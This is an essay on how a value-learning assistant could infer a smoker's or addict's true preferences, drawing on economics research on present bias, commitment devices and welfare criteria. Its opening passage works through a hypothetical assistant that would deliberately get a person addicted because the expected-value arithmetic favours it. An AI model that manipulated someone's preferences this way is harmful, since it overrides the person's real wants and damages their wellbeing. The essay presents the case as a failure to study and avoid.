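The learner discussed so far only observes behaviour. An assistant that also acts could affect the behaviour it learns from, and causing addiction is an obvious way to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann mention drug injections as one way a program might override what a person wants.

Suppose an assistant is 98 per cent sure that it knows a person's real wants, and can satisfy them to the value of 10 by leaving the person alone. It could also get the person hooked on something cheap and easy to supply. The person would then pursue it single-mindedly, and the assistant gives a 2 per cent chance to the account in which this is what they want, with a value of 600. If their real wants would still be satisfied to the value of 5, the expected value of getting them hooked is

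0.02 × 600 + 0.98 × 5 = 16.9

which is more than 10. The assistant would create the addiction although it thinks that the person almost certainly doesn't want it.

An observer who already knows a person's true reward function can recognise a new habit, because the behaviour serves that reward function badly. But a learner that is still inferring the reward function has only the new behaviour to go on, and it may mistake the habit for a preference.

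*Learning (meta-)preferences*, another online post, suggests learning from data that the assistant couldn't have influenced, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. This would protect someone who wasn't addicted a year ago. The post also proposes that the learner should treat a cause of someone's behaviour as a bias only if the person would disown it at some level, as a smoker might disown the effect of having a cigarette close at hand. People who were already addicted a year ago are harder to help, and the post lists addicts among the cases that a model of true preferences plus noise can't handle. They may say they want to carry on, and act accordingly, but if they had never started, they might have said they never wanted to.

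## What choices leave open, and the evidence that narrows it

Suppose a value learner has overcome the difficulties described so far. It observes only behaviour that it couldn't have influenced, and its model of the smoker correctly includes present bias, with the exact parameters β = 0.5, δ = 1 and α = 2. Even after observing an unlimited number of mornings, it can't determine whether the smoker is better off smoking.

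The mornings show that a cigarette looks worth +1 when it is within reach. With a β of 0.5, the enjoyment minus half of the later harm must therefore equal 1, and many pairs of numbers satisfy this:

| Enjoyment now | Harm later | Value in the morning | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 6 | 10 | +1 | −4 |

The learner that got close to −4 in the earlier example was given the enjoyment value of 6 in advance, which leaves only the last row.

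### The right choice rule and the wrong reward

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) proves that this problem is general. It extends the Boltzmann rule to any discount curve, including the hyperbolic one, and to naive, sophisticated and resolute people.

They illustrate the three types with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising one step later has a value of −16, and the benefits, worth 30, arrive one step after that. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = +1 at the start. Once the person has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. The resolute person buys the membership and exercises, the naive person buys it but doesn't exercise, and the sophisticated person never buys it. Someone who turns down a membership may therefore want to be fit as much as someone who trains every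 week.

The learner has trouble because differences in reward can cancel in the person's own calculation. Moving from the last row of the table to the first lowers the enjoyment by 5 and the harm by 10. The smoker gives the harm half weight, so the two changes cancel and the smoker behaves the same each morning. For anyone who counts the future in full, the two rows differ by 5 per cigarette.

A person's first-step discount ratio is the weight they give to the next step relative to the present. It is 0.5 for this smoker, and also for someone who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Skalse and Abate show that if this ratio differs from γ, then for any reward function the person might have, another one produces exactly the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting at rate γ. This holds for nearly every environment, since it requires only that the person's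 actions affect what happens next.

The exception is little help. If γ were 0.5, an assistant would also count the harm of 10 as 5 and could not tell the four rows apart. But with a γ of 0.5 a day, an illness next week would count for less than 1 per cent of an illness today, and hardly anyone would want an assistant to care for them with that discount. Even if the two discount curves match at the first step, the learned reward still gives the wrong policy in some environment if they differ at a later step.

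Skalse and Abate's results apply to episodic settings, where everything ends within a fixed number of steps. They need this because the hyperbolic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to infinity, which leaves some endless plans without a finite value. The restriction seems mild, since a smoker's life is finite. A more important restriction is that each theorem concerns behaviour in a single environment. They cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch on reducing the ambiguity by combining several environments, but that work covers only exponential discounters.

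A change of environment would help the learner infer the smoker's preferences. Suppose the harm of each cigarette doubled and the learner still knew β. Someone from the first row, whose harm is zero, would smoke as before. Someone from the last row would now value a morning cigarette at 6 − 10 = −4 and would almost never smoke.

If the learner didn't know β, it could infer from this experiment only that β × harm is 5, which a β of 1 and a harm of 5 explain equally well. It would also have to assume that enjoyment stayed the same when the harm changed. The theorems allow any reward function, including one in which more dangerous cigarettes are more enjoyable. The learner can infer more under assumptions that rule out such reward functions, and economists have worked out what can be inferred under some of them.

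### Variables that change only the future

John Rust in 1994 and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 showed that any exponential discount factor can fit a record of choices, given a suitable utility function. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) proves the same for present bias. Once the analyst has set the utility of one option to zero, exactly one set of utilities reproduces the choices for any present-bias factor β and discount factor δ.

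Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. The alternative is to find a variable that changes a person's future utility but not their present utility. Economists call the assumption that it leaves present utility unchanged an exclusion restriction. For example, when states announced cigarette taxes months ahead, the news changed the future price but not the present one. The size of smokers' response to the news shows how much weight they give to the future.

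Suppose two smokers are alike today, but smoking now will do one of them 4 units more harm in the next period. If α is 2 and their log odds of smoking differ by 3.2, the value of smoking differs by 3.2/2 = 1.6, so the weight on the next period is 1.6/4 = 0.4. This weight is β × δ, so either a consistent person with a δ of 0.4 or a present-biased person with a β of 0.8 and a δ of 0.5 could have it. Telling them apart requires a third period, because the consistent person gives harm two periods away a weight of 0.4² = 0.16, while the present-biased person gives it 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.20.

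Even without present bias, one such variable may not determine the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, prove that one variable narrows the possible values to a list, which is finite if values close to 1 are excluded. The list can contain two values. For example, suppose someone learns that they will gain 1 in the next period and lose 1 in the period after. If their discount factor is δ, they value this news at δ − δ², which is 0.24 whether δ is 0.4 or 0.6.

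Magnac and Thesmar had found a condition that gives a single answer, but it requires the variable to leave unchanged a quantity that combines present utility with part of future utility. Abbring and Daljord find this requirement hard to justify in practice, and point out that applied researchers often cite the result as though it were about present utility alone.

The analyst also has to know how large the future change is in units of utility, such as the 4 in the example. In these models, the analyst infers it from the choices people make once that future arrives, after setting one option's utility to zero. Abbring and colleagues acknowledge that setting this utility to zero is a substantive assumption that choices cannot refute. The assumption is awkward for addiction because the natural option to set to zero is abstaining, which is painful for someone in withdrawal and painless for someone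 who has never smoked. Giving abstaining the same utility in both conditions leaves out of the model part of what makes smoking addictive.

### Two numbers that blur into one

Abbring and colleagues tested the method on simulated choices by a million people over three periods, with a β of 0.80 and a δ of 0.50. Given the exact probability of every choice, the method recovered both numbers. Across 100 random samples of choices, the estimates of β and δ varied widely, but their product was always close to 0.40. A model with only exponential discounting, fitted to the same kind of data, gave a δ of 0.40.

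Most studies of addiction can observe far fewer than a million people, so this method would usually show that someone is impatient but not whether the impatience is consistent, as Becker and Murphy assume, or present-biased.

Real data can produce the same uncertainty. In a study of American households buying margarine, Daljord and colleagues used the prices of rival brands as the variable, reasoning that another brand's price doesn't change how much a household enjoys its own. Assuming exponential discounting, they estimated a weekly discount factor of 0.41, which, taken literally, would make a reward a year away practically worthless. The estimate might mostly reflect β, which applies once however long the delay, or it might show that shoppers don't plan their margarine purchases. Abbring and colleagues repeated the analysis with present bias, but left the results out of the published version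 because they no longer had access to the data.

Fang and Wang (2010), in *Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, used the method to study why nearly a quarter of women skip recommended mammograms. One of their variables was whether a woman's mother was still alive or had died after the age of 70. This affects the woman's own chances of staying healthy, but they assumed it does not affect how unpleasant the test is. They estimated that the women's β was about 0.72 and that the women expected their future β to be about 0.99. If these estimates are right, the women are present-biased and almost completely unaware of it.

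The assumption about mothers is open to doubt, since a woman whose mother died young may dread the test more. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *A Comment on “Estimating Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting”*, also criticise the mathematics behind Fang and Wang's claim that "almost all" data sets identify one set of preferences. The definition of "almost all" allows exceptions that are mathematically negligible, and every data set the model can generate is one of these exceptions. The claim is therefore true but doesn't show that preferences can be identified from any data the model can generate. Abbring and Daljord give an example of a model that meets the same definition even though its data reveal only the sum of two unknowns, not their separate values.

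This doesn't show that the estimate of 0.72 is wrong. Abbring and colleagues later concluded that Fang and Wang's model may be identifiable after all, although their proof covers only sophisticated people. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting* (2021) claims the stronger result of a single answer rather than a list, but again for sophisticated people making decisions over a limited period.

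Estimates from models with stronger assumptions vary widely. Fang and Wang report a β estimate of 0.338 from a study of never-married mothers choosing between work and welfare. An assistant using that figure for the smoker would infer a harm of 14.8 (5/0.338) from the same mornings, compared with 6.9 using a β of 0.72.

### Putting off quitting

Delay by itself is no evidence of present bias, even when a smoker intends to quit but keeps postponing it. Heidhues and Strack (2019) show this in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*. They study people who have to complete a task once before a deadline, such as filing a tax return, when the effort varies unpredictably from day to day. A person with no present bias might also wait, hoping for an easier day.

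In Heidhues and Strack's model, anyone's chance of doing the task rises as the deadline approaches, because fewer easy days remain to hope for. They also prove that for any pattern of rising chances and any β, some distribution of daily effort would produce exactly that pattern. The proof covers fully sophisticated and fully naive people. So if many people finish on the last day, that doesn't show that they procrastinated.

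Researchers usually estimate β by assuming a shape for the distribution of payoffs. Heidhues and Strack simulated a person with no present bias (β = 1), whose payoffs followed a uniform distribution, and estimated β under four other common assumptions. Even with the correct δ, mean and variance, the estimates ranged from 0.561 to 0.819, so all four wrongly implied present bias. Some of the wrong models fitted almost perfectly, so a researcher with ordinary data would have had little chance of noticing the error.

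This supports the argument that a rational smoker might wait for a time when quitting is easier. The argument is still implausible for someone who has waited twenty years, but we think so because of our beliefs about how much the difficulty of quitting varies, which we can't infer from the dates alone.

Researchers could infer more if they also knew, in every period, how much the person would pay to be released from the task. The benefit of waiting for an easy day shrinks quickly as the deadline approaches, while the effect of present bias changes more slowly. In Heidhues and Strack's example, five periods of such data give almost no information about β, but twenty are enough to estimate it closely if δ is already known.

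### Paying to remove tomorrow's cigarette

Abbring and colleagues suggest building the analysis around people's willingness to restrict their own future choices.

Suppose that in the evening the smoker can pay 1 to have tomorrow's cigarette removed. The sophisticated present-biased smoker expects to smoke it, which from the evening's point of view is worth −2. Paying is worth −1, so it is better by 1, and with an α of 2 the smoker pays with probability

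exp(2 × 1) / [exp(2 × 1) + 1] = 0.88

The smoker that the noise-based learner has inferred values the same cigarette at +1 at any hour. For this person, paying means losing 1 in money and 1 in enjoyment, so it is worse by 2:

exp(2 × −2) / [exp(2 × −2) + 1] = 0.018

A single purchase therefore favours present bias by 0.88 to 0.018, or about 49 to 1. Thousands of mornings favour neither account.

Charging a higher price makes a purchase stronger evidence of present bias, but fewer people will buy. If removing the cigarette were free, the present-biased smoker would accept with probability 0.98 and the other smoker with probability 0.12, so accepting would favour present bias by only about 8 to 1. At a price of 2, a purchase would favour present bias by about 200 to 1, but even the present-biased smoker would buy only half the time.

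Other kinds of smoker complicate the picture. Assume that each of them chooses with an α of 2 and, except for the naive one, expects to smoke tomorrow:

| Kind of smoker | Pays 1 to remove the cigarette | Days of smoking they predict for the next 30 | Days they would smoke away from all cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contented | 2% | 26 | 26 |
| Present-biased, sophisticated | 88% | 26 | 26 |
| Present-biased, naive | 12% | 0 | 26 |
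| A cue makes them smoke against their preferences | over 99% | 26 | 0 |
| A cue makes smoking worth more to them | under 1% | 26 | 0 |

Someone who refuses to pay is probably not a sophisticated present-biased smoker (the odds are about 8 to 1 against), but could easily be a naive one, because the odds favour a contented smoker over a naive one by only 1.1 to 1.

The last two rows show that choices about commitment can also distinguish between the two theories of cues, which a record of smoking and cues could not do. People in Bernheim and Rangel's theory would pay to have the cigarette removed. In Laibson's theory, removing it leaves the craving, so his smoker in the bar would lose 6 by going without and only 4 by smoking. Taking her cigarettes away therefore makes her worse off, unless the packet itself is the cue.

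The 49 to 1 figure assumes that the person buys the restriction only to avoid smoking. Someone might also buy it to feel virtuous or to please the seller. The reversed smoker in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, who wants to smoke and always chooses what looks worse, would buy it as often as the present-biased smoker. The evidence can therefore only help a learner compare explanations it already takes seriously.

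### Trials of commitment

The closest real test with cigarettes took place in the Philippines. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a savings account where they could deposit money for six months. The smokers then took a urine test for nicotine. If they passed, they got their money back; otherwise, it went to charity.

Eleven per cent of the smokers who received the offer accepted it. After six months, all those who had received the offer, including those who refused, were on average 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a randomly chosen comparison group. The difference remained in surprise tests after a year, when the money was no longer at stake. If the offer had no effect on those who refused it, it raised the chance of passing by about 3/0.11, or 27 percentage points, among those who accepted.

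That is a large effect, and it counts against the literal version of the cue-triggered mode, in which a penalty for smoking is useless. Cues may still matter, because people with money at stake may also have avoided the places where they used to smoke. The acceptance rate is harder to interpret. The 89 per cent who refused could be contented, naive, short of cash, or unwilling to trust the bank. Signing doesn't prove sophistication either, because a naive smoker who is certain of quitting would expect the account to cost nothing, and could sign, fail and lose the deposit.

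Schilbach (2019), in *Alcohol and Self-Control*, ran a cleaner test with 229 low-income cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. Over three weeks, he paid some of them more on days when a breathalyser showed they were sober, which reduced their daytime drinking. He also let participants choose between payments that depended on sobriety and payments that didn't.

More than half of the men were willing to give up money to have their payments depend on sobriety. About a third chose this even when the unconditional payment was larger than the most they could earn by being sober. Someone who never changes their plans would have no reason to do this, because the unconditional payment would give them more money whether they planned to stay sober or to drink. Unless these men were trying to please the researcher, they expected to drink more than they wanted to and were paying to prevent it.

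*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants got an app that let them set daily limits on their use of social media and similar apps, with changes to a limit taking effect only the next day. They used these apps for 22 minutes a day less on average, a fall of about 16 per cent. The limits were free to set, so they are weaker evidence than the rickshaw drivers' choices. Paying people temporarily to use their phones less also reduced their use after the payments stopped, as expected if current use depends on a consumption stock. The paper's estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use depends on its model as well as the data.

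Other experiments find little willingness to pay for commitment. In *Working over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015) had students divide tedious tasks between dates, then decide again when the earlier date arrived. The students tended to put off work that was immediate, as present bias predicts. When the researchers offered to make the original decision binding, 59 per cent accepted if it was free, but about nine in ten declined if it cost 25 cents. Someone with a serious problem would pay a low price, but the bias in this experiment was mild and giving in to it did little harm. The smoker calculation gives the same result. With a β of 0.9, a smoker who enjoyed a cigarette at 9.5 and suffered a harm of 10 would give in each morning, but in the evening would pay no more than 0.45 to prevent it.

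People may also accept commitments more or less at random. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022) offered 1,248 gym members contracts that rewarded them only if they met an attendance target. Many took a contract for going more often, but about half of those people also took one for going less often. A need for help with self-control can't explain taking both. People's choices of contract also had little connection with separate measures of their present bias.

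Results like these weaken the 49 to 1 figure. If 10 per cent of contented smokers would accept a lock because they misunderstood it or thought it was the expected answer, a purchase would favour present bias by only about 9 to 1. To check for this, a researcher could adapt Carrera and colleagues' design and also offer smokers the chance to pay to ensure that a cigarette is within reach tomorrow. The number who accept would help estimate how many people buy the lock for those other reasons.

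People who know they have a self-control problem may still underestimate it. In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2020) let bank customers in the Philippines choose a savings plan and set their own penalty for missing payments. Fifty-five per cent of those who signed up broke the plan and incurred the penalty. John's preferred explanation is that they chose penalties too small to change their behaviour, as a partially naive smoker would. An assistant that took every signed contract as proof of self-knowledge would leave these people worse off.

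Even refusing a deadline is weak evidence that a person fails to foresee their own delay. Heidhues and Strack prove that when the effort a task takes is drawn from the same distribution every day, a present-biased person never wants an earlier deadline, whether or not they foresee their delay. Students who set themselves deadlines must therefore expect their circumstances to change, or have some problem other than this form of present bias. By the same reasoning, a smoker who declines to set a date for quitting may know that they will keep putting it off.

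### Forecasts, cues and stated wishes

Naive people don't buy commitment, so the obvious way to identify them is to compare their forecasts with what they do. The naive smoker in the table predicts no cigarettes and smokes on 26 days, a larger mistake than the contented or sophisticated smoker would make. A learner would therefore need forecasts to identify the naive smoker and commitment choices to tell the sophisticated smoker from the contented one.

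Some of the high-school seniors who wrongly predicted that they would stop smoking may have told the interviewer what sounded good. Paying people for accurate forecasts discourages such answers, but it also turns the forecast into a small commitment device, because people lose money if they smoke more than they predicted. Researchers can reduce this problem by keeping the payments small or by asking people to predict what others like them will do.

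Allcott and colleagues found that participants, as a group, were willing to set limits but partly unaware of their self-control problems, and so somewhat overconfident. They resemble the partially naive smoker more than the fully naive or fully sophisticated one. A learner that had to classify everyone as naive or sophisticated would misclassify many of them.

Removing the cues can help distinguish cue-driven smoking from present bias. If someone stops smoking as soon as they move away from their usual places, much as many soldiers stopped using drugs when they returned from Vietnam, they were probably responding to cues. A present-biased smoker would carry on wherever cigarettes were close at hand. It is hard to remove only the cues, though, because moving house also changes a person's friends, the price of cigarettes and how easy they are to get, and a present-biased smoker would also smoke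 less if the nearest shop were an hour away. A fair test would keep cigarettes within reach and change only the surroundings.

The easiest evidence to collect is people's answers when asked whether they want to smoke. If everyone answered truthfully, a stated wish to stop would distinguish the contented smoker from all the others. But people can say they want to stop without acting on it, and, like stated regret, the answer may be what the listener wants to hear. A person with perfectly consistent plans could also say "I want to quit", meaning that they would like to have quit already, without the withdrawal. The statement is more credible when the smoker also pays for the lock.

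*Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) compares cigarette taxes with reported well-being, without asking people about smoking. In both the United States and Canada, higher taxes went with greater happiness among people likely to smoke. Respondents had no reason to think about tobacco taxes, so a wish to sound responsible can't explain the pattern. A tax also changes who smokes. If the unhappiest smokers quit, the remaining smokers would look happier even if the tax had helped nobody. Gruber and Mullainathan therefore compared people by how likely their characteristics made them to smoke, rather than by whether they smoked.

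Smokers whose habit is triggered by cues and doesn't respond to prices should dislike the tax as much as rational addicts do, so the finding fits present bias better than either of those accounts. But taxes weren't assigned at random, and governments that raise them may do other things that people likely to smoke appreciate. The result is also an average, so even if the tax caused the increase in happiness, an assistant can't infer from the result whether the particular smoker it serves became happier.

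## Which of the addict's preferences should count

Suppose a value learner has complete information about the present-biased smoker. Tomorrow's cigarette would bring enjoyment of 6 and later harm of 10. The smoker values it at −2 this evening but will value it at +1 tomorrow morning. An assistant with this information still needs a welfare criterion to decide whether to buy cigarettes. A welfare criterion is a rule for determining which of a person's conflicting choices or judgements measure what is good for them.

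One option is to count the choice the smoker makes at the moment of smoking. The cigarette is then worth +1, and the assistant should buy it. Economists have usually respected choices in this way, and the rule is hard to fault when a person's choices are consistent. But paying in the evening to have the cigarette locked away is also a choice, so anyone who respects the morning choice because it is a choice needs another reason to ignore the evening one.

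### Long-run preferences and the cigarette tax

Gruber and Köszegi judge the smoker's welfare by long-run preferences, which means setting β to 1, so the cigarette is worth −4. They support this by imagining a vote today on a cigarette tax that starts tomorrow. All the pleasures and harms at stake are in the future, so β shrinks them in the same proportion and doesn't affect the vote.

This criterion leads directly to a tax. In the morning the smoker leaves out half of the harm of 10, and a tax that feels like a loss of 5 puts it back:

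| Enjoyment of the cigarette | Morning value, no tax | Morning value, tax of 5 | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | −6 | −6 |
| 6 | +1 | −4 | −4 |
| 12 | +7 | +2 | +2 |

With the tax, the smoker gives up the second cigarette and keeps the third, consistent with their long-run preferences. Gruber and Köszegi assume that the government returns the revenue in fixed payments, so the tax changes how much people smoke without making them poorer on average.

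Their estimate for real cigarettes, at least about a dollar a pack, assumes a much milder bias (a β of 0.9). In Regulation magazine (2002), Gruber put the tax at 1 to 2 dollars for a modest bias and 5 to 10 dollars for one as strong as laboratory studies suggest. American cigarette taxes averaged 65 cents at the time of the original estimate. If smokers were time-consistent, only the cost they impose on other people would justify a tax, and a widely cited analysis put that cost at 33 cents, excluding second-hand smoke and harm to babies.

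The tax should be higher still for naive smokers. A naive smoker may say that one cigarette does no harm, and would be right if they then smoked as little as they plan to. Gruber and Köszegi therefore recommend cautious intervention for people who know they have a self-control problem and stricter intervention for people who don't, though the latter are the most certain that they don't need it.

### The evening self against the morning self

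Long-run preferences agree with the smoker's evening choice, which raises the question of why the evening self should get its way. Perhaps people judge better away from temptation. Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, grants that someone will probably decide better about taking up smoking a year before they can start. He then imagines a person who commits to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen in a year's time, to boast about it at a party tonight. Here the self who plans ahead is the reckless one, since it gets to boast while the later self faces the danger and the cold.

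A smoker's evening self can resolve to quit without having to go through withdrawal the next day, and a calm person tends to underestimate what craving will be like. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy use the phrase "dictatorship of the present" for one self deciding for all the later ones, and Rasmusen lists Glen Whitman as another critic of giving the earliest self this power.

Another argument for the evening self is that it has most of the other selves on its side. Suppose that the smoker lives through 30 days, that the harm comes after that, and that each day's self judges the cigarette of day 15:

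| Self | What is still to come | Value of the day-15 cigarette |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 | enjoyment and harm | −2 |
| Day 15 | enjoyment now, harm later | +1 |
| Days 16 to 30 | harm only | −5 |

Twenty-nine selves are against this cigarette and one is for it, but a vote among selves is a bad test because later selves will vote against almost any past pleasure whose bad consequences are still ahead of them. For example, suppose a concert on the first day gives an enjoyment of 12 and leaves a debt that costs 10 later. The first day's self values the concert at +7, and the other 29 selves, who have only the debt ahead of them, value it at −5. The vote would forbid the concert, although its long-run value is +2.

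A better defence of the long-run criterion is that it adds up the pleasures and harms of every day at equal weight, apart from ordinary discounting, instead of relying on any one self's judgment. But the discounting matters a great deal, because a person without present bias might also count the harm as 5, simply because it is far away. This person would smoke on the same mornings as the present-biased smoker, but would also have chosen to do so the evening before. Gruber and Köszegi's method removes β and keeps δ, so it values this person's cigarette at +1 and the present-biased smoker's at −4, although both cigarettes do the same damage. Rasmusen points out that modern economists generally accept steady impatience as a taste like any other, while some philosophers and earlier economists did not.

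Only the present-biased smoker disagrees with themselves over time. That disagreement gives an outsider a reason, based on the smoker's own preferences, to oppose the morning cigarette. For the steadily impatient smoker, the outsider would have to rely on their own view of how much the future should matter.

### Willing and unwilling addicts

Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who craves the drug just as strongly but is glad to crave it, and would try to restore the craving if it began to fade. Neither could stop by deciding to. Frankfurt was writing about free will, not welfare, but his distinction suggests counting the desire that the person wants to act on. An assistant using this criterion would help the unwilling addict to stop and leave the willing one alone. The criterion gives no guidance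 for the wanton addict, who doesn't care which desire he acts on.

This criterion differs from the long-run one. Frankfurt's unwilling addict is in conflict while taking the drug. The present-biased smoker thinks smoking is the better option when lighting up, and disapproves of it only before and afterwards. The person in Bernheim and Rangel's cue-triggered mode, who smokes against their own preferences, is closer to the unwilling addict.

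The philosopher Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is just another desire, so something else has to explain why it should have more authority than the rest. This matters in practice because people can pick up the wish to be a non-smoker from relatives or advertising, much as they can pick up smoking. Even so, giving priority to desires about desires protects the willing addict, whom an observer might otherwise want to cure simply because he can't stop.

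### Improvements that every self accepts

An economist who doesn't want to choose between selves can look for changes that make all of them better off. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla (2004) adopt this test in *Time-Inconsistency and Welfare*, applying to one person's selves the standard economists usually apply to changes that affect several people. They concede that the test can be weak, quoting O'Donoghue and Rabin's complaint that it often fails to rank two plans even when nearly every self much prefers one of them.

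Neither smoking nor skipping a single cigarette passes the test, because the morning self wants it and the evening self doesn't. But every self would rather smoke no cigarettes in a month than 30, again assuming that the harm comes after the month ends. On the first morning, the smoker would lose 1 by giving up that day's cigarette and gain 2 for each of the 29 later ones, a net gain of 57. On the last morning, they would lose 1 and be spared 5 for each of the 29 earlier cigarettes, a net gain of 144. They smoke anyway because each self would most like to smoke while the others abstain.

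Gruber and Köszegi note that a small tax passes this test in their model, because each self loses almost nothing by smoking slightly less and gains more from the other selves' restraint. But they assume a very long life, and Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla argue that a tax alone fails the test when life is finite. A smoker near the end of life has few later selves to restrain and just pays more, even if they would have welcomed the tax forty years earlier. A real tax falls on smokers of every age, so it benefits the young at the expense of the old, and the objection seems right for any actual population.

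They propose a voluntary smoking licence instead. The smoker pays a fee now, faces a tax on cigarettes later, and receives a payment later that makes up for the tax. Suppose that this evening the smoker pays 1.5 for a licence that puts a tax of 1.5 on tomorrow's cigarette and pays 1.2 tomorrow whether or not they smoke:

- In the morning, smoking is worth 1 − 1.5 + 1.2 = 0.7 and abstaining is worth 1.2, so the smoker abstains. Without the licence they would have had 1.
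- In the evening, the smoker avoids a loss of 2 and counts tomorrow's payment at half its size, 0.6. After the fee, they are better off by 2 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1.
- The government keeps 0.3, and the later selves avoid the harm.

Everybody gains, and a contented smoker can decline the licence and go on as before. But a naive smoker would also decline it, because they expect to abstain without help. Bhattacharya and Lakdawalla accept that no measure of this kind could win a naive person's agreement in advance, even if that person would be glad of it by the end of their life. The government would also have to stop licence holders from buying untaxed cigarettes.

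Rasmusen considers a looser test, under which a ban passes if the selves who gain could compensate the selves who lose, even if no money changes hands. For example, a ban passes if a future self would pay 20,000 dollars to prevent a vice that the present self values at 5,000. He shows that this test can justify a smoking ban even for people with no present bias, provided that they can't borrow. Suppose a steadily impatient smoker gives later outcomes a weight of 0.4, so that a harm of 10 counts as 4 and a cigarette with a benefit of 6 looks worth +2. If the later self could send back 9 in exchange for abstinence, the later self would be better off by 1. The present self would lose the 2, gain 9, and count the later self's payment as a loss of 3.6, so it would be better off by 3.4. With free borrowing, the smoker would already have moved money from the future to the present, and this case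 for a ban would disappear.

This result is awkward for anyone who wants to correct only present bias, because Becker and Murphy's rational addict, who never breaks a plan, could face a ban simply for being impatient and unable to borrow. Rasmusen himself doubts the test, partly because the earlier self cares about the later one, so a payment from the later self benefits the earlier one by less than its full value.

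### Overruling no choice without a reason

*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a criterion that uses only choices, without trying to infer what lies behind them. It keeps the strict test of revealed preference, by which x is better than y if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the person sometimes chooses each, the criterion leaves the two unranked instead of treating them as equally good. It rules out cycles in which each step is an improvement and the last leads back to the start. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that it ranks more pairs of options than any other criterion that never overrules a choice.

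Bernheim and Rangel call the time of choosing an ancillary condition, which is a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but that an outsider ignores when assessing the result. One could instead treat a cigarette the smoker chooses in the morning and one they choose in the evening as different goods, in which case the smoker's choices never contradict each other. But a cigarette that an assistant chooses would then be a third good, and none of the smoker's own choices would be evidence about it. To learn from someone's choices how to choose for them, one has to assume that the cigarette is the same good whoever chooses it and whenever they choose it.

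For a smoker who chooses without error, the criterion classifies most cigarettes as good or bad. A cigarette with an enjoyment of 4 is bad for the smoker, who refuses it both in the morning and in the evening. One with an enjoyment of 12 is good, because the smoker accepts it both times. Cigarettes with an enjoyment between 5 and 10 stay unranked, including the one worth 6. With a β of 0.9 the unranked range would shrink to between 9 and 10, so the criterion leaves more cigarettes unranked when the self-control problem is more serious.

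Random errors in choice make this worse. Someone who follows the Boltzmann rule will eventually choose every option, so there is no pair in which one option is never chosen over the other. A value learner would have to remove the errors first, which it can't do without assuming a choice rule.

Bernheim and Rangel allow an observer to discard choices that are unfit as a guide, such as those that people make when confused or manipulated. Rasmusen quotes an example from their earlier work, about American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road. They clearly want to cross safely, so an observer can discard their choice to step in front of a lorry. By the same reasoning, an observer could discard the morning choices of a smoker who believed that the harm was 5 when it was 10. The observer might also have reason to discard choices that a smoker makes when a cue leads the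 brain to forecast more pleasure than a cigarette gives.

It is less clear what is wrong with the choices of a present-biased smoker who knows all the facts. Bernheim and Rangel describe one side, which trusts the earlier choice because temptation hasn't distorted it, and another side, which trusts the later choice because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. They say that choices alone can't settle this. (They also report that some ways of refining their criterion would support the long-run standard.)

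Measuring how people feel may not settle which preferences should count. Bernheim thinks that measuring well-being directly and inferring it from choices both face serious conceptual difficulties, so he and Rangel define welfare in terms of choice itself. Unlike the noise-based learner, an assistant that followed them could detect when it had no answer, but it would still have to decide what to do about the cigarettes.

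### Temptation as a cost

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Harmful Addiction*, deny that the smoker has conflicting preferences. In their model, one person with stable preferences dislikes having tempting options within reach, and resisting them takes effort. Past use of an addictive drug makes the temptation stronger. Leaving out the effects on later periods, the model says

value of a situation = (value of the chosen option + its temptation) − strongest temptation available

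Suppose smoking has a value of −4 and a temptation of 5, and abstaining has 0 for both. An option's total is its value plus its temptation, minus the strongest temptation available. With a cigarette in the house, smoking totals −4 + 5 − 5 = −4 and abstaining totals 0 + 0 − 5 = −5, so the person smokes, which is their best option. Without the cigarette, the total is 0. They would therefore give up as much as 4 in value to have it removed, which is consistent with smoking it if it stays.

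A present-biased smoker may behave in the same way, but a tax of 2 affects the two differently. The table gives the present-biased smoker's long-run value and leaves out the revenue, which the government collects from neither because both abstain:

| Policy | Present-biased smoker | Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker |
|---|---|---|
| None | smokes, −4 | smokes, −4 |
| Tax of 2 | abstains, 0 | abstains, −5 |
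| Cigarette removed | abstains, 0 | abstains, 0 |

The tax stops both smokers from smoking, but it makes Gul and Pesendorfer's smoker worse off, because the temptation remains and the smoker now has to resist it. Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that taxes on drugs reduce welfare, that bans can increase it, and that a fall in drug use doesn't show that a policy has worked.

In a 2002 Connecticut poll on a proposed 61-cent rise in the cigarette tax, 66 per cent of smokers were against it and 32 per cent in favour, while 78 per cent of non-smokers were in favour. The smokers' opposition is weak evidence against present bias, because smokers unaware of their own bias would see no benefit in the tax, and even those aware of it might object if they expected the tax to start immediately.

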